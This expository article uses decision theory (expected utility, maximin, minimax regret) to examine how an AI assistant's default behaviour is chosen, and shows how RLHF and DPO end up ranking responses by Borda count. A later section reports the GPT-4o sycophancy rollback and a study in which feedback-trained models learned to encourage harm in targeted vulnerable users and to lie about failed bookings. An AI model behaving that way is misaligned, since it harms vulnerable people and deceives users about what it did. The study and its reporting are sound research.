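# Choosing an AI assistant's default behaviour when the user is unknown

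## What is a default policy, and what are the three rules for choosing one?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that uses a large language model to answer written requests. Its *default policy* is how it responds when it can't tell which type of user it is answering. This happens often, since a nurse, a parent or someone in a crisis could all type the same question about a drug dose. The developer has to choose one way of answering all of them in advance, and any choice will suit some of them better than others.

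Decision theory, the study of how to choose when some facts are unknown, offers three standard rules for this kind of problem. A developer can pick the response that does the most good on average, the response whose worst result for any group is the least bad, or the response that leaves no group far short of the best treatment it could have had. The three rules can lead to three different replies to the same message.

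### One reply for many senders

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains why it includes default instructions, using the example of a request for code that comes with no style guidance or context. A working programmer may want something to paste and run, while a student may want every line explained, but both could send the same request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has specified a preference. OpenAI says the assistant needs defaults because it has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or intent. Defaults also make behaviour predictable, so people can anticipate a reply without writing instructions each time.

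Users can override such a default, but the assistant sends its first reply before receiving any correction. Suppose 1,000 people send the same sentence, with nothing else in the conversation. The assistant has no basis for treating any of them differently, so choosing how to answer one is in effect choosing how to answer all 1,000. This is why the word "policy" fits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy, in the machine learning sense, as the probability of each possible response to a query. A policy may give different people different replies by chance, but it cannot tailor replies to facts about the sender that are missing from the input. The paper calls a single policy for the whole population essential when user types cannot be observed at the time of answering.

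### The blood-test example

Someone pastes in a blood-test result and asks what it means. There is no earlier conversation, no profile and no hint in the wording.

Three types of user might have sent this message: clinicians, other adults, and people in acute health anxiety. A *user type*, or group, is a set of users who would rank the possible responses alike. Sorting people into types is a simplification, which Shirali and colleagues justify by noting that finite data isn't enough to learn a separate set of preferences for every individual. Clinicians and other adults rank the three responses below in the same order, but the example treats them as separate types because they differ in how much they lose when they get their second choice.

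The *prior* is the assumed share of each type among those who might have sent the message: 30% clinicians, 60% other adults and 10% anxious people. *Utility* is a number that measures how good a response is for a given type. It differs from *satisfaction*, which is only what users report. Satisfaction can be high when utility is low. For example, an anxious person might give a long technical answer five stars and then lie awake worrying about one phrase in it.

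| Response | Clinicians (30%) | Other adults (60%) | Acute health anxiety (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Plain answer with guidance | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Brief answer with a referral | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These utilities are invented to show how the three rules differ. They are not evidence of how real patients or doctors react to such answers.

Before applying any rule, a developer can discard every dominated response. Decision theorists call a response *dominated* if some other response is better for at least one type of user and at least as good for the rest. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the advice to avoid dominated options close to universally accepted. In the blood test example, this doesn't eliminate any of the three responses, because Full is best for clinicians and other adults, Brief is best for anxious people, and Plain is better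 than Full for anxious people and better than Brief for everyone else. Manski writes that there is "no clearly best way to choose" among undominated options.

### The three rules

Write u(a, t) for the utility of response a for type t, and p(t) for the prior share of type t.

Under the **expected-utility rule**, the developer chooses the response with the highest prior-weighted average utility:

choose a to maximise Σₜ p(t) × u(a, t)

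The sum for Full is 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8. The sum for Plain is 2.1 + 4.2 + 0.3 = 6.6, and for Brief it is 1.2 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 4.1, so the rule selects Full. Of the 1,000 senders, 100 get a reply that is worth nothing to them. Giving those 100 people the best reply for them would raise the average by only half a point.

Under the **maximin rule**, the developer chooses the response whose lowest utility across user types is highest:

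choose a to maximise minₜ u(a, t)

The lowest utility is 0 for Full, 3 for Plain and 4 for Brief, so the rule selects Brief. The calculation doesn't use the shares of the types, so the result would be the same even if anxious people made up one sender in a million.

The last rule needs one more quantity. The *regret* of a response for a user type is the utility of that type's best available response minus the utility of the response given:

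regret(a, t) = max_b u(b, t) − u(a, t)

Here b ranges over the available responses. The highest utility is 10 for clinicians, 8 for other adults and 5 for anxious people. Subtracting each entry of the first table from the highest figure in its column gives the regrets.

| Response | Clinicians | Other adults | Acute health anxiety | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
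| Plain answer with guidance | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Brief answer with a referral | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Under the **minimax-regret rule**, the developer chooses the response whose largest regret across user types is smallest:

choose a to minimise maxₜ regret(a, t)

The rule selects Plain. It is no type's favourite, but no type loses more than 3 points by receiving it.

This use of regret, with uncertainty about the person rather than about the world, has a direct precedent in computer science. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) describe an automated system that must make or recommend a decision for a user without knowing the user's utility function, only a set of functions the user might hold. They picture the largest regret by imagining an adversary who sees the decision and then picks, from that set, the utility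 function that makes the decision look worst.

For a default policy, regret is the difference between two utilities. A clinician who receives the plain answer has a regret of 3 whether or not she ever finds out that a fuller answer was possible. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) instead uses the everyday sense of regret, a feeling that a person can have only after learning that another choice would have turned out better.

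Bonanno also has a table that shows how much the two worst-case rules can differ. One action pays $10, $10 or $2 depending on the state of the world, a second pays $1, $30 or $1, and a third pays $4, $18 or $7. Maximin selects the third because it never pays less than $4. Minimax regret selects the second because choosing either of the others risks missing the $30. The second action's largest regret is $9, against $12 for the third and $20 for the first. Minimax regret can therefore favour the option with the lowest minimum payoff, so it is not simply a milder form of maximin. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that maximin considers the worst outcome by itself, while minimax regret considers the worst outcome relative to the best that was achievable in the same circumstances.

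A developer can also average the regrets, weighting them by the prior. In the blood-test example, this gives 0.5 for Full, 1.7 for Plain and 4.2 for Brief, the same order as average utility gave. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that minimising expected regret always ranks options exactly as maximising expected utility does. A developer who averages regret is therefore following the expected-utility rule. Minimax regret is a different rule because it uses the largest regret instead of the average.

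### What the prior does

Only the expected-utility rule uses the prior, so its choice can change when the prior does. If the share of anxious people grows while there are still two other adults for every clinician, Full has the highest average until that share reaches about 36%, Plain has the highest between about 36% and 60%, and Brief has the highest above 60%. The maximin and minimax-regret choices don't change.

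Halpern and Leung give a sharper example, in which a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down the stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. It can carry on, go back for a new batch, or stop and check. Checking has the best average payoff if the two possibilities are equally likely, but going back is best if the probability of ten broken cupcakes rises to 51%, and carrying on is best if the probability of one does. They argue that having no idea which possibility holds is very different from believing that both are equally likely, and a rule that needs a prior forces the chooser to treat the first as the second. With the same payoffs, the robot goes back under maximin and checks under minimax regret.

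For an assistant, the prior also has a more literal meaning than in most of decision theory, because it gives the share of actual senders who belong to each type. Ten per cent of senders are in acute anxiety, and under the Full default each of them gets the reply with a utility of 0. In a textbook decision, by contrast, only one of the possible states of the world is real, and the outcomes in the others never happen. The formulas are the same in both cases. But because a default policy applies to all the types at once, maximin, which looks like extreme caution in a single gamble, becomes a rule for dividing benefits among groups of people.

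Expected utility is the oldest of the three ideas. It has roots in the 1700s, and Leonard Savage gave it its best-known axioms in 1954. The statistician Abraham Wald had set out the worst-case approach by 1945, as a rule for keeping the largest expected loss small. In a 1950 book, he defended it as reasonable for problems in which a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter" (quoted by Manski). Minimax regret goes back to the economist Niehans, in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948; roughly, "On price formation under uncertain expectations"), and to Savage, who in 1951 called plain maximin "ultrapessimistic". *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) also credits Niehans.

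### Worst-off and worst-served

The *worst-off group* is the group with the lowest utility. It can differ from the *worst-served group*, for which the model performs worst by the measure in use. That measure may be accuracy, regret or loss (the error score that training reduces).

Under the Plain answer, anxious people are the worst-off group, with a utility of 3 against 7 for everyone else. Measured by regret, though, clinicians are the worst-served group, because they fall 3 points short of their best response and anxious people fall only 2 points short of theirs. A developer would soften the answer to help anxious people, but add reference ranges and differential diagnoses to help clinicians. Clinicians could also be the worst-served group when measured by accuracy, because they might ask about rarer markers, on which the model makes more mistakes. They would still come to little harm,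 since they can spot the errors.

Which group is worst-off depends on the policy, and it isn't always vulnerable people. Under the Brief answer, which maximin selects, anxious people are the best-off group, with a utility of 5, and clinicians and other adults are the worst-off, with 4 each.

If every type had the same best available utility, regret would be that utility minus the utility received, so the type with the lowest utility would also have the largest regret. Manski identifies this as the main special case in which maximin and minimax regret agree. In the blood-test example, the best available utilities are 10, 8 and 5, and the two rules choose different policies.

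### How developers train a default into a model

A real assistant can produce an enormous number of replies to a question about a blood test, and nobody has a table of their utilities. Developers can instead collect people's choices between pairs of replies. The methods for turning those choices into behaviour largely determine the default.

A *reward model* learns from such choices to give a score, the reward, to responses that no person has judged. To get from choices to scores it needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the **Bradley–Terry model**, on which the chance of preferring one response to another depends, through a logistic curve, on the difference in their rewards:

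chance of preferring B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of B − reward of A))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. If the utilities in the blood-test table were rewards, 73% of other adults and 95% of clinicians would choose Full over Plain. Only differences enter the formula, so choices between responses cannot show how well off a group is overall. Adding 5 to every utility in the anxious column would not change any anxious person's choices. The averages would still favour Full and the regrets would stay the same, but the maximin choice would switch from Brief to Plain. Maximin requires comparing utility levels between groups, and Bradley–Terry data do not contain that information.

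In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This could pull the model far from the fluent text it started with, so developers subtract a penalty. In Shirali and colleagues' formulation, training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy, which is often the language model before this stage of training. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy and gives the reward less influence.

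**Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, trains on the same human choices without a separate reward model. For any given reward, the policy that best meets the RLHF aim gives each response its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β set to 1, a reward one point higher than another response's multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 2.7. Rearranging the equation shows that the difference in reward between two responses equals β times the difference in how much training has raised the logarithm of each one's probability. Developers substitute that expression for the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, then adjust the language model until the formula's predictions fit the choices people made.

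In their standard forms, RLHF and DPO fit one reward function to all raters' choices, which assumes that the raters share the same preferences. Shirali and colleagues call this the preference homogeneity assumption. A pool of raters that included both clinicians and anxious patients would violate it.

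## When is it right to maximise average satisfaction?

In the blood-test example, the expected-utility rule selects the full technical answer, even though one sender in ten gets nothing from it. Defenders of the rule accept this result and argue that anyone who chooses consistently and counts every person equally must accept it too. But their argument is about utility, and developers mostly measure satisfaction. Maximising average satisfaction is right only where users' reports accurately reflect how good a response is for them, and training on those reports can make them less accurate.

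### From consistent choices to an average

Leonard Savage's 1954 argument concerns one person choosing between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* sets out six axioms for that person's preferences:

1. The person can rank all acts, without cycles.
2. States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
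3. How good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs.
4. Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. The person is not indifferent between all acts.
6. The states divide finely enough that a strict preference survives any change of outcome in a small enough event.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all six postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility. The preferences determine a single set of probabilities for the states, and the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

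The sure-thing principle is the most disputed of the six. In Savage's own illustration, from *The sure-thing principle* (2012 reprint), a businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Republican would lose, so he should buy without waiting for the result. For a default policy, suppose two draft answers differ only in a paragraph that anxious readers would skip. Under the principle, the developer should compare the drafts by their effects on everyone else, however well or badly the anxious readers are doing. Someone who cares about equality between groups could reject that, since they might think that whether clinicians should get more depends on how little anxious readers have.

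Many people also violate the sure-thing principle when they gamble. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In a draw from 100 numbered tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the same 66 tickets now pay nothing instead of $2,400 in both options. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34 tickets as well. A common explanation is that the one losing ticket seems worse when the alternative was a certain $2,400.

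A default applies to many users, so the developer choosing it doesn't face a single draw of that kind. One sender of the blood-test message gets a utility of 10, 8 or 0 from the full answer. Across a million senders drawn independently from the assumed mix, the average will almost certainly be within 0.01 of 7.8. The plain answer would average 6.6, so choosing it would almost certainly lower total utility by about 1.2 million points.

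With enough repetition, the population's average satisfaction approaches the expected 7.8, but no anxious person receives 7.8, and the clinicians' gains don't compensate anxious people. Savage's axioms describe someone who would personally bear every possible outcome of their choice. A default affects many different people, so a developer who applies the same rule also needs a reason to treat their outcomes as if they were one person's possible outcomes.

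### From one chooser to many people

The economist John Harsanyi offered two arguments for maximising average satisfaction. Both build on the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived expected utility for gambles with known probabilities. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) state both arguments as theorems and examine what each assumes.

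In 1953, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who must rank social arrangements without knowing which member of society she will be. His argument has three premises. The observer's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She ranks each arrangement as she would rank an equal chance of being each person in it, with that person's preferences. If she knew which person she would be, she would rank arrangements as that person does. Together, these premises imply that she ranks arrangements by the average of everyone's utilities. An observer with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 senders would therefore rank the three answers as the expected-utility rule does.

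The philosopher John Rawls objected to deriving equal probabilities from ignorance, and held that people behind a "veil of ignorance" would choose by maximin. His objection is weaker for a default policy, because a developer can try to estimate the shares of user types. The equal chance of being each sender can then express the moral view that every sender counts once. But Mongin and Pivato point out that this reading defeats the purpose of the construction, which was to derive a moral conclusion from ignorance with as few moral premises as possible. They also doubt that an observer can fully take on someone else's preferences. A developer who has never had health anxiety may misjudge how a frightening phrase affects someone who has.

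Harsanyi's 1955 argument, the *aggregation theorem*, does not rely on the imagined change of identity. Its premises are that the preferences of each individual and of the social observer satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the observer respects unanimity. Respecting unanimity means that the observer is indifferent between two options if everyone else is, and prefers one option if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi proved from these premises that the observer must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

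The second premise of this theorem rules out a good deal, although Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". A developer might rank policies by the lowest expected utility of any type, and might also be willing to choose at random. Brief then scores 4 and Full scores 0. Giving eight senders in nine the brief answer and the ninth the full one scores 4.44, because other adults and anxious people both expect 4.44 and clinicians expect 4.67. This developer therefore prefers the mixture to either answer alone. The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom forbids that preference, because if Brief is better than Full, it must also be better than a mixture of the two. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the axiom on similar grounds in 1967, arguing that society may reasonably prefer a lottery because it gives everyone a fair chance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration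 of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists this objection among the main doubts about Harsanyi's premises.

The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal, as Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955. A developer who counted each clinician twice would satisfy all three premises.

### What choice data allow

Shirali and colleagues arrive at a weighted sum because of limits in the data developers collect. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so choice data determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between types.

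Now suppose a developer scores each response with a function f of the rewards that the types assign to it. The ranking of responses should not depend on constants that no data could reveal. Write r₁ and r₂ for the lists of rewards that two responses receive from the types, and c for a list of constants, one per type. Shirali and colleagues argue that, if the responses are varied enough, there must be a function ψ for which

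f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

whatever the constants are. Setting c to −r₁ shows that f is ψ plus a fixed number, and it follows that ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ) for any two lists r and Δ. If f is continuous, or never falls when a reward rises, only linear functions satisfy that equation. So f must be *affine*, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. Strictly, the data requirement settles the ranking and not the numbers, since the exponential of a weighted sum would put the responses in the same order.

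This excludes maximin, whose choice in the blood-test example changed when every anxious utility rose by 5. It also excludes Nash social welfare, which multiplies the types' utilities together. The original products are 0 for Full, 147 for Plain and 80 for Brief. Adding 5 to the anxious column makes them 400, 392 and 160, so the highest product moves from Plain to Full even though no anxious person's choices have changed.

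Regret is not affine either, but the result doesn't reach it. If c is the constant for type t, it appears in both terms of the regret and cancels:

(max_b u(b, t) + c) − (u(a, t) + c) = max_b u(b, t) − u(a, t)

The function f depends only on the rewards of the response it is scoring, while regret also depends on the reward of each type's best response. Shirali and colleagues note in a footnote that their result does not cover the Borda count, a voting score based on how often a response beats the alternatives, because it too depends on the other responses. Choice data can therefore support a minimax-regret policy as well as an average.

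The result concerns what developers can learn from choices, and it doesn't show that maximin is unfair. A developer with separate evidence of how well off each group is, such as measures of distress after reading an answer, could still apply maximin. The result also doesn't establish that people should be weighted equally. Shirali and colleagues choose the plain average because any other weighted sum would count people unequally, which they say needs strong justification. As in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, counting people equally is a moral premise that the mathematics doesn't settle.

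### How an average can protect a small group

Maximising average satisfaction can protect a minority, although people often assume it must sacrifice one. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one response, rating it 1 and the alternative 0.5. The other 10% find that response offensive and rate it −10, but also rate the alternative 0.5. The offensive response averages −0.1 and the alternative 0.5, so maximising the average means choosing the response the minority prefers. Training on human choices may not lead a model to choose the response with the higher average, however.

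In the blood-test example, the full answer had a utility of 0 for anxious people, which assumes it does them no harm. Suppose instead that it sets off a panic attack or a week of compulsive searching. Clinicians gain 3 points from Full instead of Plain, and other adults gain 1. Weighted by each group's share of senders, those gains total 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Anxious people make up a tenth of senders, so their loss outweighs the gains once it exceeds 15 points each. Plain is worth 3 to them, so the expected-utility rule switches to Plain when Full is worth less than −12 to them.

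The switching point depends on how common the group is. Keeping two other adults for every clinician, people who aren't anxious gain an average of 5/3 points from Full over Plain. If q is the anxious share and x is what Full is worth to an anxious person, the two answers tie when

(1 − q) × 5/3 = q × (3 − x)

| Anxious share of senders | Expected utility favours Plain over Full when Full is worth less than |
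|---|---|
| 1% | −162 |
| 5% | −28.7 |
| 10% | −12 |
| 20% | −3.7 |
| 5/14 (about 36%) | 0 |

Maximising average satisfaction protects a rare group only if someone has recorded the harm at its full size and on the same scale as the benefits. A developer who scores every reply from 0 to 10 has already decided that no harm to a 10% group can outweigh the clinicians' convenience.

Maximising average satisfaction means accepting any finite harm that occurs in a small enough share of cases. Savage's sixth axiom and the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern both have this consequence. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but *Decision Theory* answers that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The person crossing the street takes the risk and gets the money, whereas under a default policy clinicians get the convenience while someone else bears the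 harm.

### When the shares are wrong

With the original utilities, Full has the highest average satisfaction unless anxious people make up more than 5/14 (about 36%) of senders. A developer who estimates their share at 10% would therefore still choose the right default if it were really 30%. Even a larger error need not lower average satisfaction by much. If half of all senders were anxious, Full would average 4.33 and Plain 5.

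The share of anxious users also depends on whether the developer counts people or messages. Suppose 10% of users are anxious, and each of them asks about test results five times as often as anyone else. They then send 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 5/14 of the messages, which is the share at which Full and Plain tie. The share of messages gives the probability that a given message comes from an anxious user, but counting messages gives someone who asks five times five times the weight of someone who asks once. Shares can also shift after deployment, for instance if a news story about a disease sends worried people to the assistant. An error in the estimated share doesn't average out over many replies, because it affects all of them in the same way.

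Savage's theorem shows that a consistent chooser acts on some prior, but not which prior is right. A developer who assumed 10% and another who assumed 40% could both satisfy all six axioms and still choose different defaults. Harsanyi's 1953 argument has a corresponding problem, which Mongin and Pivato call the difficulty of "many impartial observers". Once observers use their own probabilities, there are as many social rankings as there are sets of beliefs.

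Differing beliefs are a more serious problem for Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Mongin and Pivato present a proof about two people and a social observer who all satisfy Savage's axioms. It shows that if the observer respects unanimity and the two people agree on at least one ranking, they can have different utilities only if they hold identical probabilities. Clinicians and anxious patients differ in both utilities and probabilities. Both groups might ask for the full answer, the clinicians because they can read it and the patients because they wrongly expect it to calm them. Greaves cites a solution from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. A developer who takes this view may override a unanimous preference that rests on a mistake, but must then judge how the answer would affect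 each group.

### Comparing people's utilities

According to Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, maximising a sum requires comparing utility *differences* across people, while maximin requires comparing utility *levels*. A developer maximising the sum must judge, for example, whether a clinician gains more from the full answer than an anxious person loses. Harsanyi shows that if each person's differences are already meaningful, anyone who can compare levels across people can also compare differences. If a clinician and a patient are equally well off before a change and equally well off after it, the change was worth the same to both. Maximising the average therefore requires less information than maximin.

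Maximising average satisfaction requires a common unit, and choice data provide one only if we assume that everyone's choices reflect the strength of their preferences in the same way. Shirali and colleagues' model makes this assumption by applying the same logistic curve to every type of user. Choosing one answer over another 95% of the time always implies a reward difference of about 3, and choosing it 73% of the time implies a difference of about 1. Suppose clinicians and anxious patients would benefit equally from their preferred answers, but clinicians choose theirs 95% of the time and patients only 73%, because they are upset. The patients' benefit would then look a third as large, and anyone averaging the inferred rewards would unintentionally give it less weight.

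The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection to Harsanyi. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500, the second $500 adds more utility than the first on that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Sen and Weymark argued that this may only reflect a taste for gambling, and that Harsanyi had given no reason to think it measures how much good the money does. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so it was legitimate to give it one based on choices between gambles. On this view, the dispute is mostly about words. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that further axioms can justify treating these utilities as measures of welfare, but that each set of axioms needs its own defence.

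### Satisfaction is not welfare

Even on Greaves's view, Harsanyi's utilities come from a person's ranking of whole outcomes, including what happens after the conversation ends, whereas a thumbs-up is a reaction to one reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why such ratings can mislead. People like having their views confirmed, they rate a reply before its later effects appear, and they often cannot see what the assistant did behind the scenes.

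OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

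The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The decision to launch is clearer evidence against relying on average satisfaction. Trials with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when such trials look good.

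OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with harms that users eventually notice, but not with those they never connect to the assistant. OpenAI also says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could capture every preference. At that scale, a harm to one user in a thousand affects 500,000 people but barely changes the average rating.

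Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training a model directly for high user ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users. Across four settings, the model gave therapy-like support, booked tickets, advised on risky actions and answered political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

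When harmful behaviour could earn high ratings from all the simulated users, it appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted it to. When a booking failed, the model told the user it had succeeded, because users could not see what had happened and rated the model lower for admitting errors.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the researchers did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

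Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, while encouraging those two and giving the rest sound advice earns 100. Training on approval would therefore push the model to use any clues that identify the two users to encourage them. If the score measured welfare instead, the same training would push the model to use those clues to help them. Without clues, as under a default policy, the model would have to treat everyone the same, and sound advice would earn 98 approvals compared with 2 for encouragement.

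Williams and colleagues only partly succeeded in preventing the behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, made little difference. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training. The experiments used small models from 2024 and no real users, and the researchers call the simulated feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

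## Does training on pooled human ratings maximise the average?

Ordinary RLHF and DPO learn from the choices of many people, and they reliably maximise average utility only when those people want roughly the same things. When raters differ, both methods rank responses by how often people choose them over the alternatives, and that ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by average utility.

### How pooling loses the average

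Suppose a developer asks raters to choose between the full and plain answers to the blood-test question, and the raters have the same mix of types as the users. With the utilities as rewards, 95% of clinicians and 73% of other adults choose Full, as before, but only 5% of anxious people do. The share of all raters who choose Full is

0.3 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.729

Full's average utility is 1.2 points higher than Plain's. A single person whose rewards differed by 1.2 would choose Full 77% of the time, not 73%. A reward model fitted to the 73% will therefore estimate the gap at about 1.0.

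To see why, write Δₜ for the difference in reward between two responses for type t, and σ for the logistic curve. The pooled choices show the average of the types' choice probabilities, but RLHF and DPO treat that figure as if it came from one person with the average reward. They would be right only if

Σₜ p(t) × σ(Δₜ) = σ(Σₜ p(t) × Δₜ)

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's derivation depends on this equation, which is only an approximation when types differ. The equation would be exact if the logistic curve were a straight line, but the curve flattens at both ends. Raising a reward difference from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of being chosen, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. Once a reward difference is large, choices therefore reveal little about its exact size.

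In the original blood-test example this error is harmless, since Full still comes first. But suppose the full answer can set off a panic attack and is worth −30 to an anxious person. Full's average then falls from 7.8 to 4.8, below Plain's 6.6. The share of raters who choose Full over Plain falls only from 72.9% to 72.4%, because nearly all the anxious raters were already choosing Plain, and no amount of additional harm to them could lower it further. Raters also choose Full over Brief 89% of the time, so pooled training still ranks Full first, although the expected-utility and minimax-regret rules would both select Plain and maximin would select Brief.

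The same thing happens in the earlier example of a response that 10% of users find offensive. About 56% of raters choose it, although its average is 0.6 points lower. The share would be the same if every rater preferred that response by 0.24 points. The developer could not tell these two populations apart from anonymous choices between the two responses, however many were collected.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that no fixed procedure can always recover the ranking by average utility if it doesn't know who made each choice, even with unlimited two-way comparisons. Their proof assumes that each person always chooses the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues proved a similar result for any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards, including Bradley–Terry.

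### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices instead ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO and to any way of sampling the alternatives. Under DPO, training raises a response's probability relative to the reference policy more when its Borda count is higher.

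With enough data, training adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives it was compared with, equals its actual win rate. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted win rate against every alternative, so responses that win more often must end up with higher rewards. An and Du (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that a developer who trains this way adopts a voting rule, even without intending to.

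The Borda count and the average rank responses in the same order if all raters share one reward function. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this also holds if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every response. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people much more than others. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who needed to know about it.

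Ignoring strength of preference, as the Borda count does, limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those people could be dangerous. But raters can still sometimes gain by misreporting which response they prefer.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer happened to show, which is harder to defend. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. The first and second are almost exactly tied when raters compare them directly, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. DPO ranks the second response highest if the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks the first highest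 if the third makes up 4%. This happens even with unlimited data.

To find out how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each group's rewards from its answers and calculated Borda counts for the answer options. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, even though it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The data are survey answers, not ratings of AI responses, so the 20% is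 only a rough guide to what happens in training.

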